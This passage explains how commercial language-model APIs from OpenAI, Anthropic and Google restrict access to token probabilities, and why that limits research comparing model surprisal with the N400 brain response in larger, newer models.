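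OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* explains how to get the probabilities of the words that a model writes and of a few of the most likely alternatives. This isn't enough for the N400, because a researcher needs the probability of "airlines" even if the model would never write it. Newer models are more restricted. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that these probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that they are available for both models if the user turns reasoning off, but only for text that the model writes.

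According to Anthropic's documentation, the field for token probabilities is always empty when developers use Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level*, on Google's developer forum, reports an error message that the older Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't support token probabilities.

The models that researchers have compared with the N400 are well behind the best ones. The three model families in EEGym date from 2019, 2023 and 2025, and the largest model has 14 billion parameters. GPT-3, which Michaelov and colleagues tested, is much larger but dates from 2020. By October 2026, OpenAI's list of updates for developers included a GPT-6 model. We don't know whether the fit to the N400 keeps improving up to such models. The companies that build them could find out without releasing any weights, because a benchmark based on surprisal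 needs only one number per word from each model.
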